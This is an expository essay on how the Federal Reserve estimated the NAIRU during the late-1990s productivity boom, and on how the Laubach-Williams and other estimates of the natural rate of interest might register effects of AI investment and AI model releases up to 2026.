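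Later data show a clear rise in productivity growth. *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s* (Wolman, 2026) reports that output per hour at nonfinancial corporations grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1971 to 1995 and by 3.1 percent a year over the next four years. Productivity had grown that fast before, but only just after recessions, when it usually rebounds. This time the expansion was already old, which made a cyclical explanation less likely. Even so, a Federal Reserve speaker said in October 2000 that economists still disagreed about how much productivity had accelerated (Federal Reserve, 2000).

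### How far the NAIRU estimates were wrong

At the end of 1994, Robert Gordon put the NAIRU at 6.0 percent, and Douglas Staiger, James Stock and Mark Watson put it at about 6.2. Gordon's *The Time-Varying NAIRU* infers that the Federal Reserve was also using a figure of around 6 percent in early 1994, when it raised rates sharply as unemployment approached that level.

*The Fed and the New Economy* (Ball and Tchaidze, 2002) reconstructs how the two academic estimates changed. The table adds official estimates for 1996 from the St. Louis Fed and from *The NAIRU, Unemployment and Monetary Policy* (Staiger, Stock and Watson, 1997).

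| Date | Whose estimate | NAIRU | Average unemployment that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1995 | Staiger, Stock and Watson | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| 1996 | Congressional Budget Office | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| 1996 | Council of Economic Advisers | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Mid-1996 | Gordon | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| July 1996 | Federal Reserve staff | 5.5–6% | 5.4% |
| Mid-1998 | Gordon | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Early 2000 | Staiger, Stock and Watson | 4.5% | 4.0% |
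| End of 2000 | Gordon | 5.2% | 4.0% |

Gordon's estimate hardly changed between 1996 and 1998, while unemployment fell by about a percentage point. The two figures for 2000 come from work dated 2001 and 2002, which means that much of the reduction appeared only after the boom had ended.

The Fed's staff moved sooner. From November 1997, they treated rapid productivity growth as temporarily holding inflation down, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *NAIRU Estimates from the Board of Governors*. Because this allowed lower unemployment without rising inflation, they included the effect in their NAIRU until August 2002, when they changed the definition to exclude it. Part of the decline in the staff's NAIRU therefore reflected a judgement about productivity, and u* itself may not have fallen as much. Gumbau-Brisa and Olivei, in *An Evaluation of the Federal Reserve Estimates of the Natural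 Rate*, inferred the natural rate from the staff's inflation forecasts and also found that it fell noticeably in the second half of the decade.

In hindsight, the error appears to have been smaller than in the 1970s. In *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy* (2018), Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell reviewed the episode using later CBO estimates. By those estimates, the labour market still had slack in 1996 and early 1997 and became appreciably tight only during 1998. Unemployment averaged 5.4 percent in 1996, so u* must have been below that, whereas the staff had put it between 5.5 and 6 percent. The error was perhaps half a point or a little more, compared with about two points in 1970, but it was enough to make the labour market look tight when it still had slack.

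### What a three-point margin of error meant

The 1997 paper by Staiger and his co-authors showed how little anyone should have relied on such estimates. Its simplest version regresses the change in inflation on the previous year's unemployment rate, with annual data from 1962 to 1995:

change in inflation = 2.73 − 0.44 × last year's unemployment

Setting the predicted change to zero gives a NAIRU of 2.73 ÷ 0.44 = 6.2 percent. Dividing by a small slope magnifies any error in the constant. If the true constant were 0.4 higher or lower, the NAIRU would be 7.1 or 5.3 percent.

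To measure the uncertainty in their fuller models, Staiger and colleagues tested a range of possible NAIRUs. For example, if the true value is 6 percent, a regression on unemployment minus 6 should have a constant of zero. They kept every value for which they could not reject a zero constant at the 5 percent level. With the GDP price index, these values ran from 4.3 to 7.3 percent. Their tightest interval, from a version of core consumer prices, ran from 4.8 to 6.6 percent. They considered even these intervals too narrow, because the method does not account for random drift in the NAIRU or uncertainty about which model is right.

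A central bank that accepted the interval could not have known how tight its policy was. With r* at 2 percent, inflation at 2 percent and unemployment at 5.4 percent, the Taylor rule gives a policy rate of 2.9 percent if the NAIRU is 4.3 percent and 5.9 percent if it is 7.3 percent. The bank also could not have been confident that the labour market was overheating, because unemployment stayed inside the interval until 1999, when it averaged 4.2 percent.

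Staiger and colleagues also warned against inferring the NAIRU from recent experience. The Council of Economic Advisers had argued that steady inflation with unemployment near 5.6 percent meant the NAIRU was near that rate. But inflation had barely changed in nine of the years between 1963 and 1995, and unemployment in the years before those ranged from 3.8 to 7.5 percent. Other shocks could easily hide the effect of slack for a year.

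The slope was much more certain than the NAIRU. In their core inflation model, a fall in unemployment from 5.5 to 4.5 percent would add 0.9 percentage points to inflation in the first year and 1.5 points over two years, compared with leaving unemployment at 5.5 percent. Unemployment fell by almost that much between 1996 and 1998, but the same measure of core inflation fell from 1.9 to 1.5 percent. The estimated slope could be right only if the NAIRU was well below 5.5 percent or something outside the model was pushing inflation down.

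The choice of NAIRU made surprisingly little difference to inflation forecasts. Three hypothetical forecasters who assumed values of 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 percent would have been about equally accurate over the previous decade, and their forecasts for 1997 differed by at most 0.7 percentage points. A year or two of inflation data therefore cannot show which value is correct. This is a problem for policymakers because the values imply policy rates up to two percentage points apart.

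In February 1999 Gary Stern, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, said he was puzzled by the fascination with the NAIRU. He cited research by Stock and Watson that put the rate somewhere between 4 and 7 percent, in remarks reproduced in Wrightson's *NAIRU*.

### How the Fed's own model changed

The Fed's staff used a large model called FRB/US to make forecasts. It had about 300 equations when it came into use in July 1996. The staff archived a copy of the model after each forecast, and Tetlow and Ironside (2005), in *Real-time Model Uncertainty in the United States*, compared 30 of these copies, up to November 2003. The table shows some of the model's forecasts for the following four quarters, in percent, next to early published figures.

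| Forecast made | GDP growth: forecast | GDP growth: actual | Inflation: forecast | Inflation: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1996 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| July 1997 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| August 1998 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| August 1999 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| August 2000 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

In the first two years, growth was higher than forecast and inflation was lower. An unexpected surge in spending would have raised both, so this combination points to an improvement in supply. Such a combination is one of the few signs of structural change that a central bank can see within a year or two.

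The staff could not use the original model to interpret the sign that way, because it assumed that productivity and labour supply followed fixed trends. Nearly any surprise in output therefore counted as a change in demand. As the errors accumulated, the staff added equations that raised projected productivity whenever output came in above forecast. In the July 1996 version, potential output grew by about 2 percent a year. By January 2001, its annual growth was above 5 percent for some dates.

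The staff overcorrected. A model that raises its estimate of potential output after every strong quarter will also raise it when the strength comes from a stock market boom. The August 2000 forecast missed the coming slowdown by 3.7 points, and after the 2001 recession the staff lowered their estimates of potential growth, even for years long past.

Statisticians were also revising the historical data. The model's July 1996 forecast put GDP growth for that year at 2.2 percent. The first complete figure was 3.1 percent, and by 2005 the official figure was 4.4 percent. More than half of the eventual error came from revisions that no forecaster could have known about.

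Staff also changed their view of the Phillips curve. The sacrifice ratio, the number of percentage-point-years of extra unemployment needed to lower inflation by one point, rose from about 2¼ in the February 1997 model to about 4¼ in the November 2003 model. Inverting these ratios gives a rough estimate of the slope, with a year of unemployment one point below u* adding about 0.44 points to inflation in the first model and 0.24 in the second. The model builders had also lowered the NAIRU, but Tetlow and Ironside report that this alone did not explain the data well enough.

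In other staff research, *What's Happened to the Phillips Curve?*, Brayton, Roberts and Williams (1999) found that a standard Phillips curve gave an unstable NAIRU in the 1990s, and that either of two changes to the equation made the NAIRU stable again. The staff had detected a change by then, but several explanations fitted the same few years of data.

The uncertainty also affected policy advice. Tetlow and Ironside calculated which version of the Taylor rule would have worked best in each copy of the model. The best weight on the output gap rose from about 0.2 in July 1996 to nearly 1 in late 2003. A policymaker who distrusted point estimates and used the model to find a good rule instead would have arrived at very different rules within eight years.

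### How Greenspan reached his view

Greenspan started from an inconsistency in the data. Labour costs per unit of output rise by the growth in pay minus the growth in productivity. If pay grows by 3.5 percent and productivity, as first reported, by 0.4 percent, unit labour costs rise by 3.1 percent. If prices then rise by only 2 percent, profit margins should shrink, but profits were strong. At the September 1996 meeting, Greenspan noted that wage growth was clearly accelerating while prices were not. In the transcript that Wolman quotes, he said this made sense "only if productivity is indeed rising a lot faster than our statistics indicate".

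He also doubted the statistics because companies were investing heavily in information technology, which made little sense if they gained nothing from it. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, lists the kind of evidence he collected from executives. Shops and wholesalers used inventory systems to hold less stock, trucking companies used satellite navigation to avoid empty return trips, and manufacturers designed products on computers to reduce waste.

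Two economists on the Fed's staff, Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman, found a further problem in 1996 when they split the official productivity data by sector. Corporations were doing reasonably well, but the data implied that output per hour in unincorporated businesses, many of them in services, had been falling for many years. It is hard to believe that so many service businesses became steadily less productive while they were buying computers, so the official data were probably missing some of their output. This was good evidence that measured productivity growth was too low, but weaker evidence that growth had accelerated, because a constant understatement would have lowered measured growth in the 1980s by just as much.

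Company reports have a similar weakness. Musalem recalls Robert Solow's 1987 observation that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A chairman who trusted enthusiastic executives then would have expected the productivity gains almost a decade too early. The argument from wages, prices and profits was stronger because it relied on current data for the whole economy.

According to the St. Louis Fed, Greenspan also thought inflation was low because workers who feared losing their jobs to automation were asking for smaller pay increases. That would lower u* even if productivity growth had not changed. But this explanation does not fit easily with his own remark that pay growth was accelerating, and the later revisions support the productivity explanation more directly.

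Ball and Tchaidze doubt that the Fed needed any special insight. They estimated a rule that related the policy rate to inflation and unemployment from 1987 to 1995. After 1995 the actual rate fell increasingly below the rate the rule prescribed, by as much as 2.4 points in early 1999. Most of the difference disappeared once they replaced unemployment with the gap between unemployment and a falling NAIRU. On this view, the Fed followed its old rule with a lower NAIRU, and outside economists using only inflation and unemployment lowered their NAIRU estimates by about as much.

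The result is less damaging to Greenspan than it looks. Ball and Tchaidze had only a few estimates from each source, so they drew straight lines between them. Their NAIRU series for Staiger and his co-authors falls from 5.7 percent at the end of 1995 to 4.5 percent in early 2000, which implies about 5.0 percent in mid-1998. The committee could not have known that figure at the time, because it depends on an estimate published in 2001. Gordon's actual estimate for mid-1998 was 5.5 percent. A rule with a falling NAIRU describes what the Fed did, but in 1996 someone at the Fed still had to judge that the NAIRU was falling.

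### The case for higher interest rates

In May 1997, Al Broaddus, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, accepted that productivity might have accelerated but drew the opposite conclusion about policy. He argued that if productivity is growing faster, firms expect higher profits and workers expect higher pay, so they borrow to spend some of that future income now, on new plant or a better house. But the economy has not yet produced the extra output, so demand will exceed supply unless real interest rates rise to make people wait.

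In Taylor rule terms, Broaddus was saying that r* had risen. His colleagues at the Richmond Fed argued in their research that real rates should rise at least one for one with trend productivity growth. Similarly, Federal Reserve governor Laurence Meyer said in 1999 that real rates might have to change even with inflation on target and no output gap. A Taylor rule with a fixed r* can't allow for this.

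Greenspan's argument was about slack and Broaddus's was about r*, and a central bank that believed in the productivity boom would have had reason to act on both. Lowering u* from 5.75 to 5 percent reduces the Taylor rule rate by 0.75 points. Raising r* by as much as productivity growth rose at nonfinancial corporations, from 1.9 to 3.1 percent, increases it by 1.2 points. By these rough numbers, the net effect is a slightly higher policy rate, so a committee that missed the acceleration entirely would have made two errors that largely offset each other.

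The inflation that Broaddus predicted did not arrive at first, as he acknowledged in May 1998 after dissenting in favour of higher rates in November and December 1997. Some evidence still supported his argument. Business investment in equipment had grown by 10.5 percent in the year to early 1997, much as the argument implied, and long-term real interest rates were rising.

By May 1999 Greenspan had largely come to agree. He was not ready to raise the rate, but he told members who wanted to signal tighter policy that the arguments were "strongly on your side". The committee raised the rate the next month. Staff simulations for the February 2000 meeting, which Williams cites, also showed that faster productivity growth would raise demand more quickly than supply in the near term, so real rates had to rise sooner. Broaddus was probably right that rates had to rise, but about two years early.

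### Why inflation stayed low

The simplest explanation for the delay is that wages lag behind productivity. Ball and Moffitt (2001), in *Productivity Growth and the Phillips Curve*, propose that workers judge a fair pay increase by the increases they are used to. Suppose trend productivity growth rises from 1.5 to 3 percent, but workers still expect pay to outpace prices by 1.5 percent. With inflation at 2 percent, they accept pay increases of 3.5 percent. Unit labour costs then grow by 0.5 percent a year instead of 2 percent, and competition makes firms pass on some of the saving in lower prices.

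To test this, Ball and Moffitt added the gap between productivity growth and an average of past wage growth to the Phillips curve. This gap had a strong effect and explained the change in the relationship between inflation and unemployment after 1995. Even a modest effect could change the NAIRU substantially. If lagging wages took half a percentage point off inflation each year, then with a Phillips curve slope of 0.44, unemployment could be about 1.1 points lower without inflation rising.

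The effect is temporary because workers eventually come to expect larger raises. After a productivity slowdown, workers should likewise keep asking for raises that the economy can no longer support, which would help explain why the NAIRU rose in the 1970s. The evidence is limited because post-war American data contain very few large shifts in productivity growth, and economists proposed the theory when they already knew what it had to explain.

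Williams reaches a similar conclusion by simulating an acceleration in productivity in the New York Fed's model, in which wages and prices adjust slowly. Inflation is lower for a sustained period if households and firms recognise the change only gradually, but the effect is less than a tenth of a percentage point if they recognise it at once. People who think the improvement is temporary do not spend much more, so lower costs reduce inflation, whereas people who expect it to last spend and borrow more at once, much as Broaddus described, and the extra demand offsets the lower costs.

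If this is right, the low inflation that the Fed was trying to explain came partly from the public's slowness to recognize that productivity growth had sped up. An acceleration that everyone expected in advance would do much less to hold prices down. Williams stresses that the size of the effect depends on the model.

Several other factors also held inflation down in those years. Musalem lists smaller budget deficits, lower military spending after the Cold War, expanding trade and migration, and the recession in Asia, which sharply lowered commodity prices. Daly adds deregulation and stable food and energy prices.

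Fiscal restraint is the least convincing explanation of why inflation stayed low while unemployment fell. It reduces spending, which lowers inflation mainly by raising unemployment. Tighter budgets may still explain why interest rates did not have to be higher, because they leave more saving for private investment.

The Asian crisis began too late to be the main cause of low inflation. Core inflation had already fallen from 3.0 percent in 1995 to 2.6 percent in 1996, before the crisis started in mid-1997. It also did not rebound in 1999, when Asia was recovering. The crisis probably extended the period of low inflation.

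Cheap imports are a more serious rival explanation, because they lower prices at any level of unemployment, as they did in Britain at about the same time. But Brayton and colleagues included the usual measures of supply shocks in their standard American Phillips curve and still found low inflation hard to reconcile with low unemployment. Changes in how the government measured consumer prices contributed even less. By CEPR's figures, they lowered measured inflation by less than 0.3 percentage points, mostly after 1996.

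The slow response of wages to faster productivity growth therefore looks like the largest single cause, with import prices also contributing. It is hard to be more exact because the changes all happened within about four years and there is only one such episode to study.

### What the Fed did with the interest rate

The committee raised the rate in March 1997, and the minutes describe "a clear need for a preemptive policy action" against inflation. It then kept the rate at 5.5 percent until the autumn of 1998. Ball and Tchaidze quote the journalist Bob Woodward, who credited Greenspan with refusing to raise rates when traditional models called for it. That is roughly true of 1996, but not of March 1997.

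The committee never cut rates to accommodate faster productivity growth. As Musalem points out, it held the policy rate above 5 percent while core inflation fell from about 3 percent towards 2, so the real rate rose. Using the figures in the first table, the policy rate minus core inflation rose from about 2.65 percent in 1996 to 3.3 percent in 1997. Only 0.25 points of that rise came from the March rate increase, and the rest came from falling inflation that the committee chose not to offset, an approach known as opportunistic disinflation.

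A real rate of 3 percent was about the same as the peak of the previous tightening. Whether it was restrictive depends on r*, which was probably higher then than now and may have been rising.

The Federal Reserve cut interest rates by a total of 0.75 percentage points in late 1998 in response to Russia's debt default and the near collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Broaddus later called the last cut a kind of insurance and said the committee should reverse it once the danger had passed. From June 1999 the committee reversed all the cuts and then raised rates further, as rising share prices made consumers wealthier and demand grew faster than productivity, even though productivity growth had picked up.

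Greenspan's judgement therefore changed policy mainly by preventing some rate increases in 1996 and 1997. Powell describes him as repeatedly asking the committee to wait one more meeting for clearer signs of inflation. Waiting was fairly safe because people no longer expected a small rise in inflation to become a large one, and the committee could still raise rates if he was wrong. By the time professional forecasters fully accepted the productivity acceleration, in 2000, the policy rate was more than a percentage point higher than when Greenspan first argued that productivity was accelerating.

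## Estimating the natural rate of interest, from 2003 to the AI boom

Broaddus's case for higher interest rates in 1997 depended on how much the natural rate, r*, had risen because of faster productivity growth, but nobody could observe r*. *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* (Laubach and Williams, 2001) used a Kalman filter to infer it from output, inflation and interest rates. A journal published a version of the paper in 2003, and the New York Fed still updates the estimates every quarter. Investors and central bankers follow them closely, so the estimates are an obvious place to look for an effect of AI on interest rates.

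### The Laubach-Williams model

The model rests on a simple inference. If the real interest rate stays at 2 percent and output neither gains on potential nor falls behind it, r* is probably about 2 percent. If output keeps falling behind, r* must be lower. Six equations turn this into an estimate:

output gap = a × recent gaps − γ × (recent real rate − r*) + noise

inflation = recent inflation + κ × last quarter's gap + import-price effects + noise

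potential output = last quarter's potential output + trend growth + shock

trend growth = last quarter's trend growth + shock

r* = c × trend growth + z

z = last quarter's z + shock

The first equation describes how interest rates affect spending. Using data from 1961 to 2000, Laubach and Williams estimated a at 0.94 and γ at 0.10. If the central bank held the real rate one point above r*, output would fall by about 0.1 percent a quarter at first and eventually settle about 1.8 percent below potential. The second equation is a Phillips curve with the output gap in place of unemployment and an estimated slope, κ, of only 0.04.

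The fifth equation links r* to growth, for the reason Broaddus gave. The estimate of c was close to 1, so a one-point rise in trend growth raised r* by about one point. *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest Redux* (Laubach and Williams, 2015) used data to 2015 and estimated c at 1.3. Everything else that could affect r*, such as ageing, government debt or demand for safe assets, goes into z. The model contains no data on any of these, so it can't show why z has moved.

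### What one strong quarter does to the estimates

Suppose output is 1 percent higher than the model predicted, while inflation is exactly as predicted. Then either potential output or the output gap has risen. In the original estimates, a typical shock is 0.63 percent for the level of potential output and 0.36 percent for the gap. If we treat last quarter's estimates as exact, the filter attributes 0.63² ÷ (0.63² + 0.36²), or about three-quarters, of the surprise to potential output.

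A rise in potential of 0.75 percent in one quarter is 3 percent at an annual rate, but the filter treats most of it as a one-off. The estimated shocks to trend growth are 0.039 times as large as those to the level of potential, which gives a Kalman gain of 0.038, so estimated trend growth rises by about 0.11 percentage points.

The other 0.25 percent means that spending was stronger than expected at the current interest rate. That could be noise, or r* could be higher than the model assumed. Suppose the filter assigns a tenth of the 0.25 percent, or 0.025 percent of output, to r*. An error of one point in r* changes the gap by only about 0.1 percent, so z has to rise by about 0.24 points to account for that 0.025 percent.

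| Hidden variable | Approximate change after the strong quarter |
|---|---|
| Level of potential output | +0.75% |
| Output gap | +0.25% |
| Trend growth | +0.11 points |
| z | +0.24 points |
| r* | +0.36 points |

The real filter makes all these changes jointly, so the figures are only a guide, but they show that one ambiguous quarter can move the estimate of r* a lot. Inflation data should eventually show whether the extra output was a rise in potential output or in the output gap. However, a gap of 0.25 percent adds only 0.01 percentage points to inflation in the next quarter, and the ordinary noise in quarterly inflation is about 0.7 points.

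A boom in data-centre construction and a rise in productivity would both show up first as strong output, and both would raise the estimate of r*. The construction boom should work mainly through z and the rise in productivity through trend growth, but the model can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. It would also respond slowly, because at a gain of 0.038 the estimate of trend growth takes about four and a half years to reflect half of a lasting change.

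### Why the estimates are so imprecise

The average standard error of r* in the main version of the 2001 model was 2 percentage points, and in other versions it ranged from about 1 to 2.5. Over forty years, the estimate of r* varied only between 1.3 percent (in 1992) and 4.5 percent (in 1965). With the main version's standard error, a 95 percent interval around the middle of that range would cover every estimate.

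Even how quickly the model's estimates should respond to new data is uncertain, because of the pile-up problem. When a hidden trend drifts only slightly compared with the noise, the amount of drift that best fits the data is often exactly zero, even if the true amount is not. This happened to Laubach and Williams with both trend growth and z, and accepting those estimates would have made r* a constant.

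They avoided this problem with a method by Stock and Watson, which uses a test to measure the strength of the evidence for a break, then works out how much drift would typically produce a result that strong. For trend growth, the test statistic was 1.51, just below the 1.55 needed for significance at the 10 percent level. This gave the ratio of 0.039 used above, with a 90 percent interval from 0 to 0.103. At the top of the interval, the model's estimate would reflect half of a change in trend growth in less than two years.

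The evidence of drift in z was stronger, but this step has drawn the sharpest criticism. Buncic (2021), in *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate*, argues that the later version of the model applies the Stock-Watson method to z incorrectly. The number this method produces controls how steeply z, and therefore r*, declines in the published estimates.

Fiorentini, Galesi and colleagues (2026), in *Unobservable no more*, identify a deeper problem. If interest rates had no effect on the output gap, the gap would contain no information about z. If the gap had no effect on inflation, nobody could tell z apart from potential output. In the current version of the model, with data to early 2025, they estimate both effects at about 0.07, so close to zero that r* is very hard to estimate precisely. Longer samples won't reduce the uncertainty much, because little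 of it comes from errors in the estimated coefficients.

They solve this by assuming that the real interest rate tends to return to r*, which narrows the margin of error considerably. They estimate that about half of any gap between the two closes in two years. The assumption is plausible if the central bank corrects its mistakes fairly quickly. But if the bank misjudged r* for a decade, as it misjudged u* in the 1970s, the assumption would pull the estimate of r* towards the bank's mistaken one.

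### Real-time estimates since the 1990s

Laubach and Williams compared estimates of r* that used only earlier data with estimates that used the whole sample. The typical difference was 0.9 percentage points, slightly more than the typical variation in r*. About a tenth of the error disappeared each quarter, so halving it took more than a year and a half. Real-time errors were probably larger, because even the estimates limited to earlier data used revised figures and coefficients from the full sample.

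Using a poor estimate of r* could still be better than assuming a constant. In their simulations of a central bank following the Taylor rule, a combined measure of economic instability was 34 percent higher when the bank used the real-time estimate than when it knew the true r*, and 53 percent higher when it assumed that r* was always 3 percent.

In *Comparing Apples to Apples* (2025), on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, Sophia Cho and John Williams reconstructed what the models would have shown at the time by running them on the data available in each quarter since 1995. They used both the original model and a simplified 2017 version by Kathryn Holston, Laubach and Williams, which leaves out import prices. In the simplified version, r* rose by 1¾ points during the productivity boom of the late 1990s and then fell by as much, mostly because of changes in estimated trend growth.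 Broaddus could have cited the higher estimate to support his argument, but only until it fell.

The 2008 financial crisis moved the estimates faster. The original model's r* was about 2 percent in 2007, ½ percent in mid-2009 and around zero by the end of 2010. With the policy rate near zero and inflation around 1½ percent, the real rate was about 3½ points below the 2007 estimate of r*, which should have produced a strong recovery. The recovery was weak, so the filter repeatedly overpredicted output and lowered its estimate of r*.

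The model can respond to a large shock within a year or two, but it is much worse at identifying the cause. When households spend years paying off debt, growth is also slow at low interest rates, and the model would estimate a lasting fall in r* even if their spending later recovered.

### What the pandemic changed

The collapse and rebound of output in 2020 violated the model's assumptions so badly that the New York Fed suspended publication of its estimates. It resumed in May 2023 with two changes to the model, which *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest after COVID-19* (Holston, Laubach and Williams, 2023) describes. The first allows for much larger noise in the pandemic years, so the filter gives those quarters less weight. Fiorentini and colleagues estimate that noise in the last three quarters of 2020 was more than seven times its normal size. The second adds a temporary fall in potential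 output, which the New York Fed measures with an index of how strict government lockdowns were. With these changes, estimated r* at the end of 2022 was close to its pre-pandemic level.

These adjustments were possible because modellers knew when the pandemic began and what had caused output to fall. An AI shock would have no agreed starting date and no equivalent of the lockdown index. If output departed from its usual pattern, modellers would have to decide whether to treat the new data as noise and risk missing a real change.

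### Estimates of r* in 2026

Bond prices offer another way to estimate r*. The US government issues bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices (TIPS), and their yields imply a real interest rate for a period several years ahead. That rate also includes compensation for risk and for holding bonds that are harder to sell, and term structure models try to remove this compensation. A third approach is to look for slow-moving trends shared by interest rates and inflation in many countries. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑Pandemic Global R* (2026) does this for eighteen countries.

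The table lists recent estimates for the United States. The Fed officials' figure is their median longer-run projection of the policy rate, 3.1 percent, minus the 2 percent inflation target. Most of the figures come from the St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC's Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026), and the newest Laubach-Williams value comes from Reuters' *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate* (2026).

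| Estimate | Period | r* |
|---|---|---|
| Trends across eighteen countries | 2024 | 0.5% |
| Holston-Laubach-Williams model | Late 2025 | Just under 1% |
| Fed officials' longer-run median | March 2026 | 1.1% |
| Average of six measures | Late 2025 | 1.4% |
| Laubach-Williams model | Second quarter of 2026 | 1.65% |
| TIPS, for the decade starting ten years ahead | Late 2025 | Just over 3% |

In August 2026 the Fed's policy rate was between 3.50 and 3.75 percent, or about 1.6 percent after subtracting 2 percent for expected inflation. That was almost exactly neutral according to the Laubach-Williams model, more than a percentage point above neutral according to the international trends, and well over a point below neutral according to TIPS. Kitco's *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says* (2026) reports that Fed officials' median estimate put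 the rate about half a point above neutral. The article describes new work by Vasco Cúrdia of the San Francisco Fed, who estimates a medium-run r* that also responds to less persistent shocks and finds that policy was stimulating the economy by that measure.

The officials also disagree with one another. In January 2026, Employ America's *FOMC Tracker* (2026) listed neutral policy rates of 2.13 percent for Stephen Miran and 3.63 percent for Raphael Bostic, a difference of 1.5 percentage points.

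In *Are Financial Markets Good Predictors of R‑Star?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), Cho and Williams tested which kind of estimate had best predicted the real policy rate three years later. They found that raw TIPS yields had essentially no predictive power. The Holston-Laubach-Williams estimate did better, and adding a term structure model to it did not improve the forecasts. This is a reason to discount the 3 percent figure, but it is not strong evidence for the Holston-Laubach-Williams estimate, which explained only 16 percent of the variation in real rates and had a typical error of 1.9 percentage points. Williams also helped build that model. The test period had only a few large swings in real rates, so one or two of them could have decided the result.

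Changes in r* may be easier to estimate than its level. The international study estimates that the American rate rose 1.1 points from 2019 to 2024, with a 95 percent interval from 0.2 to 2.1, while its interval for the 2024 level is wider, from about −1.5 to over 2 percent. The Laubach-Williams estimate rose from 1.36 percent in early 2025 to 1.65 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Investors interviewed by Reuters attributed the rise to AI investment and government borrowing, but the model doesn't use data on either.

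### How AI could raise or lower r*

AI can change r* by changing how much firms want to invest or how much households want to save. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) describes a disagreement among Federal Reserve officials about the direction of the effect. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise r* because firms need capital to use the technology and households that expect faster wage growth will save less. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, and Miran argue that AI will cut costs and expand capacity so much that real rates can be lower for some time without overheating the economy.

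The Warsh-Miran argument is closer to Greenspan's point about slack than to a claim about r*, so it justifies lower rates only until spending catches up with capacity. If Broaddus was right, that could happen quickly.

The investment effect is the easiest to see. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), annual capital spending by the five largest investors in AI data centres is on course to rise from $200 billion in 2024 to nearly $1 trillion by 2027, compared with total private investment of about $5.5 trillion. But private investment as a share of GDP has been roughly flat since 2018, because housing investment has fallen. r* depends on total demand for funds, so the boom has probably put less upward pressure on interest rates than its size suggests. That pressure will increase if housing investment recovers while data-centre spending continues.

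Expected income is harder to observe. Its effect depends on how many people expect to benefit and how soon they start to spend. The Minneapolis Fed article points out that technology makes up about 15 percent of American output but only 7 percent of consumption, and that r* depends more on consumption growth than on output growth.

Other effects could lower r*. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, more income will go to people who save a large share of it. Suppose 5 percent of national income moves from workers who save a tenth of it to shareholders who save four-tenths. Saving rises by 1.5 percent of national income, and r* falls unless firms want to invest that much more. Workers who fear losing their jobs may also save more. A rapid fall in labour demand would strengthen both effects, so r* could fall even while productivity growth was rising. Because the Laubach-Williams model links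 higher growth to a higher r*, its estimate of r* would then move in the wrong direction until its estimate of z had fallen enough to offset the effect of growth.

But fear does not always raise saving. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an argument by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish that advanced AI should raise long-term real rates whether people expect it to make them rich or to kill them, because either way they have less reason to save.

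Rachel (2025), in *What next for r\*?*, estimates the size of some of these effects with a model of saving and investment in advanced economies. He puts r* between 0 and 1.2 percent now and expects it to fall by half a point by 2050 if ageing and slow productivity growth continue. In his AI scenario, stronger investment and weaker saving raise it by perhaps one point over five years. A loss of faith in the safety of government bonds could add about as much, while more borrowing for pensions and a retreat from globalisation could each add about half a point. The one-point rise after 2020 is therefore consistent in size with an AI effect, but also with several other causes. It was also more abrupt than Rachel's model can easily explain, according to the international study.

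### Did AI news raise r*?

Christensen and Rudebusch tried to separate these causes by looking at how bond prices moved when news arrived. They used four term structure models to estimate daily the real short-term interest rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. These estimates rose by 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

They then listed three kinds of events. The 52 fiscal events include official cost estimates of large bills, surprise budget deals and elections that changed the outlook for deficits. The 26 AI events are releases of major models by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The third kind is the Fed's rate-setting meetings. They measured the change in r* from the day before each event to the day after, and added up the changes. If AI news had caused the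 rise in r*, much of that rise should have happened around the model releases.

The table shows the results in percentage points.

| Term structure model | Total rise from low | Fiscal windows | AI windows | Fed meeting windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bonds and TIPS | 0.96 | 0.17 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Ordinary bonds, TIPS and surveys | 1.47 | 0.34 | −0.35 | −0.39 |
| TIPS only | 1.23 | 0.18 | −0.26 | −0.16 |
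| TIPS only, adjusted for liquidity | 1.00 | 0.21 | −0.23 | −0.06 |
| Average | 1.16 | 0.23 | −0.28 | −0.23 |

Fiscal news accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and that contribution is not statistically significant. The estimates of r* fell around AI releases. The average daily change was significantly below zero in three of the four models, though only at the 10 percent level in two of them. The declines were spread fairly evenly across the releases.

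The Fed meetings were included because investors might wait for the Fed's view of AI before changing their own, in which case AI's effect would show up at the meetings instead of at model releases. Sebastian Hillenbrand had found that almost all of the fall in long-term interest rates from 1989 to 2021 occurred in three-day windows around these meetings, perhaps because investors had waited in this way. Christensen and Rudebusch confirmed the pattern for the years before 2020. From then on, r* rose overall but fell slightly around meetings.

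They offer several possible reasons for the fall around AI releases. Investors may share Warsh's view that AI will hold inflation down, expect people to save more because the future has become less certain, or expect AI to increase tax revenue, which would make government debt safer. Neither saving rates nor surveys of expected inflation support any of these explanations so far.

### Can three-day windows capture slow changes in belief?

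A model release gives investors new information only if the model is better or worse than they expected. By 2024 they could expect improvements every few months, and bond prices would already have reflected those expectations. A fall in r* after a release might mean that investors think AI lowers r*, or that they think AI raises it and found the new model disappointing. The method cannot separate these explanations without a measure of what investors expected.

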